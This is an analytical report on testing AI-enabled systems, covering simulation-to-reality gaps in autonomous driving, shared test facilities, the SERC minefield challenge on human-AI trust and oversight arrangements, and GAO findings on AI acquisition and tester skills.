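Fremont and colleagues made one of the clearest early comparisons between simulation and a full-size car, a Lincoln running Baidu's Apollo driving software. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before hesitating, and the length of the hesitation. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

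About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The team chose two of these to repeat on the track, along with three tests that were safe but close to unsafe ones and two that were safe by a wide margin. They ran each several times with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. Of the 8 track runs of tests that were unsafe in simulation, 5 (62.5%) were also unsafe on the track, and in one the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 track runs of tests that were safe in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were also safe on the track.

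This is an excellent result for finding failures. If the simulator's overall rate was right, random tests from the same scenario would have been unsafe only about once in 50 runs. But the results are much weaker evidence about the tests the simulator passed. Only five of the 15 runs were tests with a wide margin, and five clean runs show a reliability of just 55% at 95% confidence. The simulator passed nearly 1,270 tests, and if only 2% of those are unsafe in reality, it missed about as many dangerous cases as it found.

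The distances also varied. In one test, the closest approach was 4.8 metres in simulation and between 3.4 and 14.4 metres in five runs on the track. The equipment may explain part of this variation, since someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. But the driving software also behaved differently when the team repeated identical simulations.

A newer experiment had much worse results for pure simulation. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small indoor car around obstacles with two kinds of software. The end-to-end design is a single network that turns camera pictures into steering and speed. The modular design finds obstacles with a depth sensor, plans a path and follows it. On an easy course neither design ever failed, in simulation or in reality. On a harder course and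 in an unfamiliar room, the numbers of failed runs were:

| Course and design | Pure simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder course, end-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder course, modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, end-to-end | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, modular | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

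Across the easy and harder courses, none of the five simulated failures recurred on the real car. Of the 24 runs that the software passed in simulation, it passed 17 (71%) on the real car. On the harder course, the end-to-end design always failed in simulation and the modular design never did, so a buyer with only the simulation results would have chosen the modular design. On the real car, the end-to-end design never failed on that course, while the modular design failed half the time.

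Sensing caused most of the trouble. When the researchers gave the modular planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs in both worlds. Mixed reality, which keeps the real sensors, had the same number of failures as reality in every row. This is promising, but it comes from one small car and a few runs per row. The simulated car also turned left much more sharply than the real one. The error in its turning radius was 45% for left turns and 14% for right turns, probably because the digital model was calibrated on right turns.

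Other comparisons show that some kinds of result carry over better than others:

- Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, tested three lane-keeping networks on a 1:16-scale car. Corrupted images caused more failures, and more severe ones, on the real car than in simulation. Adversarial images did the opposite, so testers who rely on simulated attacks would overestimate the danger. The networks' uncertainty in simulation still helped to predict the real outcomes well enough to halve the number of physical tests.
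- Saeed and colleagues ran three steering controllers with two route planners, 60 runs in all, on a tenth-scale car and in a matched simulation. The combinations came out in much the same order in both, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.94 (1 means an identical order). But changing the planner affected the smoothness of the commands at least four times as much on the real car. The simulated car held exactly the speed it was told to, while the real one exceeded it.
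- Kadian and colleagues, whom Saeed and colleagues also cite, compared nine navigation models on an indoor robot. Success in simulation and in reality had a correlation of only 0.18. After they adjusted the simulator's settings it rose to 0.844, so a poor simulator can sometimes be repaired.

*Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (Saraswat, Vishe and Singh, 2026) found some scenarios in which simulation and proving-ground tests of driver assistance in production cars were largely interchangeable. It proposes thresholds for how closely the two must agree before a regulator accepts a virtual test. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a procedure that fine-tunes each simulated scenario with data from the track run it should match. This is a fair check of the vehicle model,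 since the simulated and real cars then face the same situation. But because the tuning uses data from the track run, a match doesn't show that engineers could have predicted the result beforehand.

Such shares are hard to find for most simulators. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 107 compare sensor data or the software's detections, but only 26 report collision rates and 8 report how often a system passed or how often a driver had to take over. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for paired tests that report both kinds of disagreement, false confidence and false alarms.

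Some researchers use several simulators instead of a track. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as a true defect if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This filters out faults peculiar to one simulator. But simulators can share mistakes, as the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students did. If all three leave out dust, their agreement doesn't show how the vehicle would behave in it.

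### Facilities and shared tools

The best-known military example is the F-35 Joint Simulation Environment at a naval air station in Maryland. Pilots sit in replica cockpits and fly together against simulated aircraft and air defences, in numbers and of types that no outdoor range can provide. The Pentagon needed 64 trials there to complete the fighter's operational testing. Testers finished them in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, more than four years later than planned. A main reason for the delay was that the simulator was not ready, and engineers had to show that it matched the real aircraft and threats closely enough. Simulation is therefore not always the quick option. The simulator also runs in real time because people fly it, so it was useful for the situations it could create rather than the number of trials it could run.

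JATIC, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, is a set of open-source software tools from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, mostly for testing networks that interpret images. The tools can check a dataset for gaps, add blur or noise to images, or search for adversarial examples, and a common interface lets testers combine them. Programmes that use the tools supply their own models and data. For example, a team testing a mine detector could avoid writing its own test software but would still have to collect the pictures of mines.

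Engineers can use the X-62A and DARPA's converted F-16 for flight tests. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems sets out a process for a Joint Digital Autonomy Range, but a written process is weaker evidence of a working facility than an aircraft that already flies. For ground tests, Fremont and colleagues used GoMentum Station in California, which had 19 miles of road and 48 intersections in 2020.

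Euro NCAP, the European body that gives new cars safety ratings, formally accepts virtual tests of driver assistance and active safety in its 2026 programme, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. The Euro NCAP (2025) protocol requires manufacturers to first qualify their simulation models against set criteria. It also defines "perfect perception", in which every object within the sensors' idealised field of view appears with 100% certainty. A simulation that assumes perfect perception can test whether the car brakes early enough for a pedestrian it has detected, but not whether the camera would have detected the pedestrian, which is usually the main doubt about a learned component.

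The newest facility, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), tests models rather than vehicles. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched it on 24 July 2026 to test models on data their developers have never seen. NIST (2026) invites organisations to supply either a dataset with a task or a model. Those who supply data learn how well leading models do the task, and those who supply models can compare them with others on the same data and scoring. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and plans to publish the scores with their uncertainty.

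AITE launched with three tests and results from one model. All three tests involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page. NIST plans four phases, and the first will add only a very limited number of tests and models. NIST eventually wants AITE to have hundreds of tests and enough security for sensitive but unclassified government data. A team with a mine detector could not yet rely on AITE to test it.

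### Saving effort and tuning to the test

The main reason to share test beds is that a validated simulator is expensive, so it makes little sense for every programme to build one. In the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 80% of the studies released no code, data or other test material, so anyone who wants to repeat their work has to start almost from nothing. Shared tests also make results comparable. If two contractors test their detectors on different pictures, the buyer can't tell whether the better score reflects a better detector or easier pictures.

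Developers may tune their systems to the test, even without intending to cheat. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a detector, each of which would find 90% of mines when in service, and tests them all on the same 500 pictures. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 92.5% on average. The team fields that version and reports 92.5%, but it will still find only 90% of mines. As a shared test becomes more popular, more versions compete on it and the best score overstates performance by more.

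Withholding the data, as with the independent test set in the Pentagon's manual, makes such tuning harder. Teams can still learn something about the data from each score, so the organiser should also limit how often they can submit, and should replace the pictures from time to time. But secrecy also means that a developer whose model fails can't examine the pictures it got wrong, and outsiders can't check the labels.

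Developers may also be unwilling to hand over a valuable model. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot that may help. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of proprietary models in cryptographically secure environments. "Double-blind" presumably means that the developer can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the model's inner workings.

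None of this solves the problem of tuning to a simulator. Suppose developers train design A in the simulator until it copes with a moderate number of stones, and testers then use secret simulated tracks with the same moderate number. The design will pass and still fail on real gravel. To detect this, testers have to withhold real data recorded on tracks that neither the detector's developers nor the simulator's makers have used. A shared simulator makes such tests easier to afford, because programmes can split the cost of the track. The tests are also more necessary when programmes share a simulator, since one wrong assumption about gravel would affect every detector developed with it.

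## The minefield challenge of 2024 and 2025

Seven student teams shared one simulator in the research competition that the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC) ran in 2024 and 2025. They had to guide troops through a simulated minefield using an AI mine detector whose accuracy depended on the ground and the time of day. They could change anything about the system except the detector. According to SERC's *Research Highlight* (2025), the sponsors were the Pentagon's research and engineering office and the Army's Armaments Center. The teams came from the University of Virginia, Virginia Tech, Purdue, George Washington, Arizona, Stevens and Old Dominion.

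Engineers already have design patterns for making safe systems from parts that can fail, such as the two brake circuits in a car. Beling, who led the project at first, hoped the teams would find similar patterns for trustworthy systems.

### Operation Safe Passage

In the scenario, troops have to cross a mined area, which is mapped as a network of points joined by links. At each point, a drone films the links ahead. An AI model or a human expert then estimates from the film how likely each link is to contain a mine. The system chooses a link, and an uncrewed ground vehicle drives along it, removing any mine it meets so that the troops can pass.

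The AI is much faster than the expert, but the expert is more accurate in some conditions. To give both realistic error rates, SERC used data from four test events, held at 10:00 and 22:00 at site A and at 09:00 and 21:00 at site B. The ground was a 10 by 10 grid of rocky, sandy, grassy, wooded and swampy squares.

Four events provide little data for building a simulator. Each site had only one event at night, so nobody can tell whether a poor result at 22:00 came from the darkness or from that night's weather. If the five kinds of ground were equally common, each event covered 20 squares of each kind. Even a detector that judged all 20 correctly would have shown only that its reliability on that kind of ground was at least 86%, at 95% confidence.

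The simulator was a Python program that took its settings from a SysML model of the mission. A team could write its decision rules into a template file, or a person could type in decisions while the mission ran. SERC gave the teams a simple version at the end of September 2024 and, later that autumn, a more realistic one that used the data from the test events. On its sample map, SERC placed the mines as an Army field manual describes, in lines with safe crossing points, and scattered some nuisance mines at random.

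At first, SERC also assumed that the ground vehicle would find and clear every mine. A mine that the detector missed therefore caused a delay but no deaths, so the teams had little reason to look more slowly and carefully. SERC made the mines lethal in the last part of the competition.

Beling wanted lethality in the scenario because it may change how people trust AI, and the research on this is mixed. Some studies found that people trust AI more when they see less risk. In another study, when artificial smoke filled a corridor and an alarm sounded, most participants followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" instead of leaving by the marked exit they had come in through, even after the robot had proved unreliable. But a simulated operator feels no fear, so lethal mines change its behaviour only if a programmer writes a rule for it.

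### Three heats and seven methods

The competition had three rounds, which SERC called heats. In summer 2024 the teams wrote trust requirements and chose their methods of analysis. In autumn they built prototypes in the simulator. In spring 2025 they adapted their designs to lethal mines, additional agents and more difficult surroundings. SERC described the teams' early work at a workshop in September 2024, and Meno and Saliba described their final methods a year later:

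| Team | First heat | Final method |
|---|---|---|
| George Washington | Compared ways to combine people and AI | A framework for evaluating such combinations |
| Purdue | Compared architectures in simulation | An extension of George Washington's framework, with reinforcement learning |
| Old Dominion | Compared the AI with the expert | A modular, transparent simulation |
| Stevens | Analysed the AI's and the expert's results statistically | Statistical analysis and repeated random simulation |
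| Virginia Tech | Looked for ways to address trust in design | A V-model with added steps for trust and for the people in the system |
| Virginia | Used reinforcement learning to plan routes | Reinforcement learning with explainable statistics and risk monitoring |
| Arizona | Tested architectures against measures of mission success | Did not take part in the final heat |

Arizona's work shows how much a team has to decide before it can simulate anything. In *Trusted AI SE*, Cornejo, Salado and colleagues asked whether the soldiers should wait until the path is clear, walk with the ground vehicle or follow some distance behind it. They also allowed for an enemy who blocks communication links, distorts messages or inserts false ones, such as a report that a mine is gone. They planned 100 random runs for each combination of mission plan and architecture, which is enough to compare average times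 roughly but not to show that a path is safe. If no soldier dies in 100 runs, the team can claim with 95% confidence only that at least 97% of missions would pass without a death.

Cornejo and colleagues had three measures of success: the time to clear a path, the likelihood that it is clear, and its trustworthiness. They defined a trustworthy path as one that the soldiers believe is safe. This measures trust rather than trustworthiness, since soldiers can believe a path is safe when it still has mines. Their advice to separate predictions from actions is more useful. The detector might report "clear, 80%", and a separate rule would determine whether 80% is enough, given how much harm a mistake would do at that point.

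Durham's *Trusted Artificial Intelligence in Life-Critical and High-Risk Environments* describes the University of Virginia's method. Statistical models estimate how reliable the AI and the expert are in the current conditions, and a program trained by reinforcement learning uses the estimates to choose the next move. An engineer can read the statistical models and see, for example, that the program gave the AI little weight because the ground was swampy. Durham reports that, in simulation, decisions became more transparent and the team could manage risks as they arose.

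Durham also calls the AI and the expert "independent" predictors. The environment affects them differently, but both judge the same drone's recordings, and both may miss a mine under a bush, just as a camera and a radar miss some of the same mines.

The rule against improving the AI did not stop teams from adding a second learned component, a routing program trained by reinforcement learning. This program needs testing just as the detector does. It may learn strategies that work only in the simulator, for instance if every training map follows the field manual's layout. Testers could check for this with maps on which the mines follow no pattern.

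### Ratings instead of results

Beling had presented a different plan for the judging in November 2023, when the imaginary system was still called FireDog. Teams would compete for $250,000 in research awards, and their scores would depend on measured performance and on the novelty and usefulness of their engineering methods. In the last stage, they would face scenarios they had never seen, which would have worked much like the Pentagon's independent test set.

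Meno and Saliba report that judges used a seven-point scale to rate how far they agreed with twelve positively worded statements about each team's work. The statements covered the sponsors' three questions, as well as design patterns, risk monitoring, best practices and novel approaches. SERC dropped the highest and lowest scores, and counted only judges from the sponsors and industry to remove academic bias.

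Both precautions make sense. Dropping the highest and lowest scores limits the effect of one hostile judge. Scores of 1, 5, 5, 6 and 6 average 4.6, but the middle three average 5.3. Academic judges might have had a stake in the outcome, because researchers from Virginia Tech and Stevens led the project and both universities had teams in it. The later assessment of the methods was less detached than the judging, because Sami Saliba, who presented the results for SERC in 2025, had been a member of the Virginia team.

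A rating is a judge's opinion of a method, and a judge can strongly agree that a design builds trust without knowing how many mines the troops would hit. Many people also tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content, so survey designers often mix positive and negative wording. This tendency may not change the order of the teams, but it makes a high score hard to interpret.

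### Eleven ways to combine people and AI

George Washington University's team studied what the person and the AI should each do. Many official rules, like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, require human control but leave the details open. The EU's AI Act also requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. In its account of the 2024 workshop, SERC (2025) notes that people often prescribe a "human in the loop", but that the hard part is deciding where to put the human and working out how this affects performance and risk.

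Singh and Szajnfarber (2023) illustrate the usual vocabulary with Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, so the operator is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is "on the loop". If the operator is distracted, a semi-automatic Patriot may let an enemy missile through, while an automatic one may shoot down a friendly aircraft.

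These two terms don't cover every arrangement. Singh and Szajnfarber examined missile defences, self-driving cars, driver assistance, email, AI assistants and facial recognition at borders, until further cases added nothing new. They then built a classification around three questions:

1. Whose action does the task require: the person's, the AI's or both?
2. If only one of them is essential, does the other step in on its own initiative (oversight) or only when asked (delegation)?
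3. Does the other one act on the system directly, or only indirectly, through information, warnings or settings?

When only one party is essential, the answers lead to eight arrangements. Some of the examples here come from Singh and Szajnfarber, and others are invented to fill the gaps:

| Who does the task | Role of the other | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | AI oversees | AI-on-the-loop: automatic emergency braking | AI-over-the-loop: lane departure warning |
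| Person | AI helps when asked | AI-along-the-loop: adaptive cruise control | AI-under-the-loop: an app that suggests a route |
| AI | Person oversees | Human-on-the-loop: Patriot in automatic mode | Human-over-the-loop: an operator who sets a drone's level of caution |
| AI | Person helps when asked | Human-along-the-loop: a car that asks its driver to take over | Human-under-the-loop: someone who identifies an object for a stuck robot |

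In three more arrangements, both the human and the AI must act. In a human-AI team, each does part of the task. A human approver accepts or rejects the AI's single plan, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. A human selector chooses from several plans.

The classification appeared in print in *Preposition Salad* (2025) and at greater length in *Architecting Human-AI Systems for Effective Collaboration and Oversight* (2025). Its boundaries are not entirely firm, as Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, treats approval as a kind of oversight, not as a case in which both the human and the AI must act. This disagreement matters less to an engineer than stating which arrangement a requirement means. "A human shall supervise the detector" could describe at least four arrangements, and each needs a different test.

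Singh also links the arrangements to causes of failure, such as time pressure and too much trust in the AI. For example, a veto is little use if the operator has two seconds to use it. Singh therefore recommends that designers allocate the tasks, list the likely pitfalls of the chosen arrangement, and then check whether the system will encounter them in service.

### AI alone, people alone and an approver

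In September 2024, Singh and Szajnfarber, in *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, compared three arrangements on a small map, in a version of the minefield problem that they called Silverfish. Every activity in their simulation takes a fixed time:

| Activity | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Drone scans a link | 1 |
| AI analyses a link | 1 |
| Human expert analyses a link | 30 |
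| Human approver reviews the AI's results | 5 |
| Ground vehicle drives along a link | 20 |
| Ground vehicle clears a mine | 40 more |

With a human approver, the AI first classifies all the links ahead as clear or not clear and attaches a confidence to each answer. The approver takes five minutes to decide whether these confidences are high enough. If one is no better than 50/50, the approver sends that link to the human expert. The results were:

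| Arrangement | Average time | Average mines hit |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75.6 minutes | 0.216 |
| AI with a human approver | 101.8 minutes | 0 |
| Humans alone | 212 minutes | 0 |

Singh and Szajnfarber report in their summary that AI alone hit 0.26 mines per run, but this is probably a slip. They also report that the AI hit one mine in 18.4% of runs and two in 1.6%, which makes 0.184 + 2 × 0.016 = 0.216 mines per run. The lower figure also fits the times. Runs in which the AI hit no mine took 67 minutes, and adding 40 minutes per mine gives an average of 67 + 40 × 0.216 = 75.6 minutes.

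The figure for humans alone is also uncertain, because one of their charts gives 137 minutes instead of 212. The longer time fits the fixed times better. An expert needs 29 minutes more than the AI for each link, so five links would add 145 minutes to the AI's 67, for a total of exactly 212. To get 137, experts would have to analyse 2.4 links, which is possible only as an average over different routes.

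The approver does better than dividing missions between experts and AI. If a commander used experts alone on 19% of missions and AI alone on the rest, the average time would match the approver's 101.8 minutes, but the vehicle would hit about 0.17 mines per mission instead of none. The approver would keep its advantage even if humans alone needed only 137 minutes.

On time alone, however, the expert isn't worth consulting. Suppose a link has a 50% chance of containing a mine, and that both the link, on average, and the detour take 40 minutes. With a perfect expert, the vehicle takes the link in 20 minutes if it is clear and the detour in 40 if it isn't, for an average of 30. Consulting the expert therefore saves 10 minutes but takes 30. Ten minutes is the most that checking a single link can save on average, whatever the probability of a mine or the length of the detour. The expert would break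 even only if a mine added 120 minutes instead of 40.

The same difficulty applies to the simulated approver. Approval adds 34.8 minutes per mission compared with the AI's mine-free runs, or about 160 minutes for each mine avoided. That delay is not worthwhile if the ground vehicle can clear any mine in 40 minutes without anyone getting hurt, but it is well worthwhile if a mine can kill soldiers. The best arrangement therefore depends on the assumption about the ground vehicle, and the approver would be more attractive if a real vehicle missed even a few mines.

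The approver's perfect record depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the expert never lets the vehicle hit a mine. This held for the simulated experts on this map, but Meno and Saliba describe the competition's human expert as having "varying reliability". The second is that the AI's confidence is low whenever it is about to send the vehicle onto a mine, because the approver consults the expert only when confidence is low. If the detector had been as overconfident as the Air Force's missile-finding program, the approver would seldom have called in the expert.

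### When the map changes

A year later, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, modelled more of the arrangements and varied the map size, the terrain, the mine density and the confidence of the person and the AI. They separated the task of classifying a link as clear or not clear from the task of choosing the route. The vehicle could not turn back and had to remove any mine it met. The problem resembles the Canadian Traveller Problem in mathematics, in which a traveller looks for the shortest route but discovers whether a road is blocked only on reaching it.

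No person took part as an operator. Singh and Szajnfarber wrote rules to stand in for human behaviour, including these:

- **Human approver.** The approver demands a minimum confidence from the AI. The minimum falls after each correct answer, as trust builds up, and rises by 20% after the vehicle meets a mine.
- **AI-along-the-loop.** The person delegates links to the AI but becomes more suspicious with every "clear" in a row. The suspicion disappears when a mine turns up or a link is marked as unclear.
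- **AI-on-the-loop.** The AI overrules the person only if it disagrees and its confidence is at least 10% higher.
- **Human-AI team.** The person and the AI each take the kinds of terrain on which they have done better in the past.
- **Strategic approver of routes.** The person may replace the AI's route with a safer one if it takes at most 15% longer.

The rule for the approver resembles how real people behave, as they tend to check reliable automation less and less. But the 20% loss of trust after a mine is an assumption. Real operators may lose 5%, or refuse to use the AI again, and a different value could change which arrangement comes out best. Singh found that some arrangements were sensitive to changes in trust, and concluded that testers should vary it deliberately.

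Singh and Szajnfarber analysed the results with an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether differences between groups are larger than chance would produce. The arrangement, the environment and the interaction between them all had statistically significant effects. An interaction means that the effect of an arrangement depends on the environment. As an invented example, an approver might make missions 20% longer on a small map but 60% longer on a large one. A programme that tested only on the small map would badly underestimate the delay on the large one.

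When Singh and Szajnfarber enlarged the simulated map but kept the density of mines and the confidences the same, the relative performance of some arrangements changed a great deal. This is possibly because the rules about trust had more time to take effect in a longer mission, so an approver may have become much less demanding by the time the first dangerous link appeared. Combinations of people and AI also didn't always perform somewhere between AI alone and humans alone, so testers can't use those two cases as limits on how a combination will perform.

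Statistical significance is a weak test for a simulation because researchers can produce as many runs as they like. Suppose two arrangements differ by one minute on average, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. With 100 runs of each, the difference would be indistinguishable from noise. With 100,000 runs of each, it would be more than seven times its standard error and highly significant, but still too small to matter to a commander. The large changes on bigger maps are therefore better evidence than the ANOVA that the arrangement matters.

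SERC (2026) came to a similar conclusion after its 2025 workshop, where Singh and Szajnfarber presented this work. In key points written partly with Google's Gemini, SERC warned that combinations of people and AI often behave unpredictably and need their own tests. These points summarize the workshop and are not separate evidence. The simulation supports a narrower claim. Singh and Szajnfarber kept the AI's technical performance the same, changed only how the person worked with it, and got significantly different results. A test of the detector alone would have missed those differences.

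### Recommendations on artifacts, infrastructure and skills

Meno and Saliba drew recommendations from the teams' work for each of the sponsors' three questions. For the question on activities and artifacts, they advise engineers to write explicit trust requirements, record how they calibrate trust, and hold design sessions with the people who will use the system. They say engineers should then test and revise at regular intervals, and eventually combine all this in one systems engineering framework.

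For infrastructure, Meno and Saliba want simulations with people in the loop, large modular simulations that cover many conditions, and displays that show operators what the system is doing. They also recommend ways to test how a system recovers from disturbances. For the workforce, they would hire first for technical proficiency, as a foundation for work across disciplines, and then assess how well people adapt and judge risks under pressure. They recommend regular exercises and workshops to keep these skills current.

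Most of these recommendations are sensible, and some match problems the teams ran into. The Silverfish results show why a trust requirement needs numbers, since the case for the approver depends on the confidence at which the expert takes over. The call for simulations with people in the loop addresses the competition's most obvious gap. The recommendations on skills have the least evidence, because student teams in a simulated mission can't show which skills a professional team needs over the years it takes to develop and support a weapon.

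SERC says the competition found explicit trust requirements and scenario-based design with users to be "essential practices across all participating teams". But if every team used these practices, nobody can know how a team without them would have done. SERC's final technical report, *Trusted Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Engineering Challenge* (2025), says the teams developed and demonstrated effective methods. The teams did develop methods, but to demonstrate that these are effective, SERC would have needed a comparison group and a measured outcome, such as the number of mines hit on unseen maps.

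The same applies to SERC's other aim, which was to find out whether student competitions are a good way to do such research. SERC concluded that the format led to rapid innovation and knowledge sharing. Purdue did build on George Washington's framework, but SERC had no conventional research project on the same problem to compare the competition with.

Tom McDermott, SERC's chief technology officer, called the challenge the first competition to isolate trust between people and machines as a main outcome. Singh and Szajnfarber's simulations, however, represented trust as a threshold in a program and did not measure it in real operators. Saliba lists evaluation with real operators and general ways to measure trustworthiness among the next steps. Meno and Saliba also want to study what happens when engineers can inspect and modify the detector, which the competition's rules did not allow.

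Singh intends the simulation for choosing which arrangements to test with people, and this is probably its best use. An experiment with people costs far more per run than a simulation, so it helps to discard the arrangements that do badly under every plausible rule for trust. Those that do well under some rules and badly under others are worth testing with real operators.

SERC could also test its recommendations by repeating the competition with a different design. It could randomly assign some teams to write trust requirements and hold sessions with users, give all teams the same simulator and budget, and compare their mine counts and times on maps that no team has seen. Seven teams would barely be enough. If three teams used the practices and four did not, those three would take the top three places by chance once in 35 competitions even if the practices made no difference. Any less clear-cut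 result would be hard to distinguish from luck, so SERC would need more teams or several rounds.

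## Teams, skills and independent testers

The student teams in the minefield challenge started with a finished detector and a simulator. A professional team also has to buy the detector, negotiate for access to its training data, and test new versions for as long as the army uses it. The competition's advice is to hire first for technical proficiency, but it doesn't specify which kinds this work requires.

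### Seven skills for one mine detector

A team that develops ordinary brakes already has designers, testers, safety specialists, buyers and drivers. A learned component adds work with data and statistics, and changes most of the other jobs. The convoy's team needs at least these skills:

| Skill | Task | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineering | Collect and label pictures, and keep those for testing separate | Pictures of the same mine end up in both the training set and the test set, so the detector scores too well |
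| Statistics and test design | Decide how many mines to lay, and where | After a few misses, the team keeps adding mines until the score reaches 96% |
| Safety analysis | Look for ways the whole vehicle could cause harm | Nobody asks what the brakes do if the detector's computer restarts during an alarm |
| Human factors | Design and test the operator's part | The picture is too small to judge on a shaking screen |
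| Operational knowledge | Explain how convoys really travel | Drivers prefer to set out at dusk, but the requirement covers only daylight |
| Security | Protect the data, the model and the vehicle | Someone tampers with the training pictures so that the network ignores one type of mine |
| Contracting | Secure rights to data and access for testers | The contractor won't show anyone the training pictures, and the contract doesn't oblige it to |

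One person may have several of these skills, but the people who have them need to work together because a discovery in one field usually creates work in the others. Suppose a driver mentions that convoys set out at dusk. The statistician calculates that testing at dusk on both sand and gravel requires 148 more mines. The data engineer needs pictures taken at dusk, the human factors specialist has to check whether operators can judge them, and the buyer has to find out whether the contract covers the extra work. If separate offices reviewed the design one after another, the driver's remark might come after the Army had signed the contract.

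### What agencies lacked when they bought AI

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, interviewed officials at five agencies and examined 13 AI purchases in detail for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Officials at all five agencies had trouble getting access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers.

A Department of Veterans Affairs team buying software to help assess benefit claims struggled to write criteria for comparing bidders because it had too little technical expertise. Officials at the federal cybersecurity agency who were buying a system to detect unusual network activity could not easily get data scientists and cybersecurity experts, and their work fell behind.

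The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a model that estimates damage to buildings from aerial pictures, but not the rights it needed to share the results with other agencies and the states. For another system, which helps communities plan for disasters, FEMA saved time by using an existing contract, but then could not require the vendor to do further testing after the award. FEMA has since retired both systems, though GAO does not link the retirements to these contract problems.

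FEMA officials also noticed that the damage model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record. Colleagues elsewhere who used the same contract might therefore have relied on the model without knowing about either problem.

Maven, a Pentagon programme that searches imagery for possible targets, began without clear written requirements because officials wanted the technology quickly. They then found that they could not hold vendors accountable for the weekly deliveries the programme needed. Maven's officials have since formed teams of computer scientists, software engineers, testers, cybersecurity experts and product managers. They also gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before buying more. After a two-day meeting on data rights, officials still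 wanted more training on the subject.

The Army turned down licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year in proposals for the targeting AI of the XM-30, a new infantry combat vehicle. The fees would have come to more than $500 million a year for the whole fleet.

These cases suggest that the skills matter, but GAO did not measure whether purchases with more experts led to better AI. The 13 purchases are not a representative sample. GAO also started with problems that most of the five agencies had raised and then checked that all five had them, so their agreement is partly a result of the method. The explanations come from the officials, who may prefer to blame a shortage of experts rather than their own decisions.

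Officials at the agencies also told GAO that they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO examined required its staff to record what they had learned. All four have agreed to change this.

### Training and whether it works

Officials in several of the armed services struggle to compete with private companies for people with digital skills, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). The services can also train their existing staff. In February 2025 the Defense Acquisition University, which teaches the Pentagon's buyers and engineers, released TST 0520, a course on testing AI-enabled capabilities. The Pentagon's research and engineering office announced the course as part of a new credential system (OUSW(R&E), *AI-Enabled Capabilities Requiring T&E*, 2025). People earn a credential by completing a set of courses and a final project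 or assessment.

A 2023 National Academies study recommended that the Air Force put a senior leader in charge of AI testing and train its testers in AI. The new course meets part of the second recommendation, although it is for the whole department. The Air Force's operational test centre also made talent management a key issue in its plans of February 2024. GAO reviewed those plans but did not assess how far the centre had carried them out, so they do not show whether its testers are better trained.

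The announcement of TST 0520 gives no results, so it doesn't show whether people who take the course find more faults. The West Point experiment is slightly encouraging, since the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians. However, the cadets were users rather than testers, and they differ from civilians in many ways besides their training.

The university could measure the effect of its course by randomly choosing which applicants take it first, then asking everyone, including those still waiting, to test the same model, in which engineers have planted 20 faults. Suppose those still waiting find half the faults on average, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With about 30 people in each group, the university would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the average to 65%. This would be a small study for an organisation that regularly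 trains people, and much more informative than attendance figures.

### Testers inside the team

Pentagon policy directs programmes to set up an integrated product team for testing, in which the programme manager and the testers work together. Programmes are supposed to do this early, but the policy does not specify when. GAO examined eight weapon programmes, and officials for nearly half of them had not asked testers for advice on the acquisition strategy, the plan that shapes what goes into the contract. Some programmes formed the test team only after finishing the strategy.

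Testers then have to ask for things that the contract doesn't include. Air Force testers told GAO that getting data and models from a contractor has sometimes taken an extra year of negotiations. If the contractor retrains the mine detector every month, the testers would be a dozen versions behind after a year. A tester who helped plan the contract could have asked for the data while companies were still competing for the work and had a reason to agree.

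Testers on the team can also report a fault on the day they find it. Testers at the Air Force Test Center traditionally did not share their findings until the final report was signed. If a fault in a learned component came from mislabelled training pictures, the developers might spend weeks training new versions on the same pictures before they heard about it.

Navy testers told GAO that many programmes choose to delay testing while they deal with other problems, and that the current system gives managers no incentive to involve testers early. Managers also have reasons to wait. An early test may reveal a fault that puts the programme's funding at risk, and if the test comes years later, the manager may have moved to another job.

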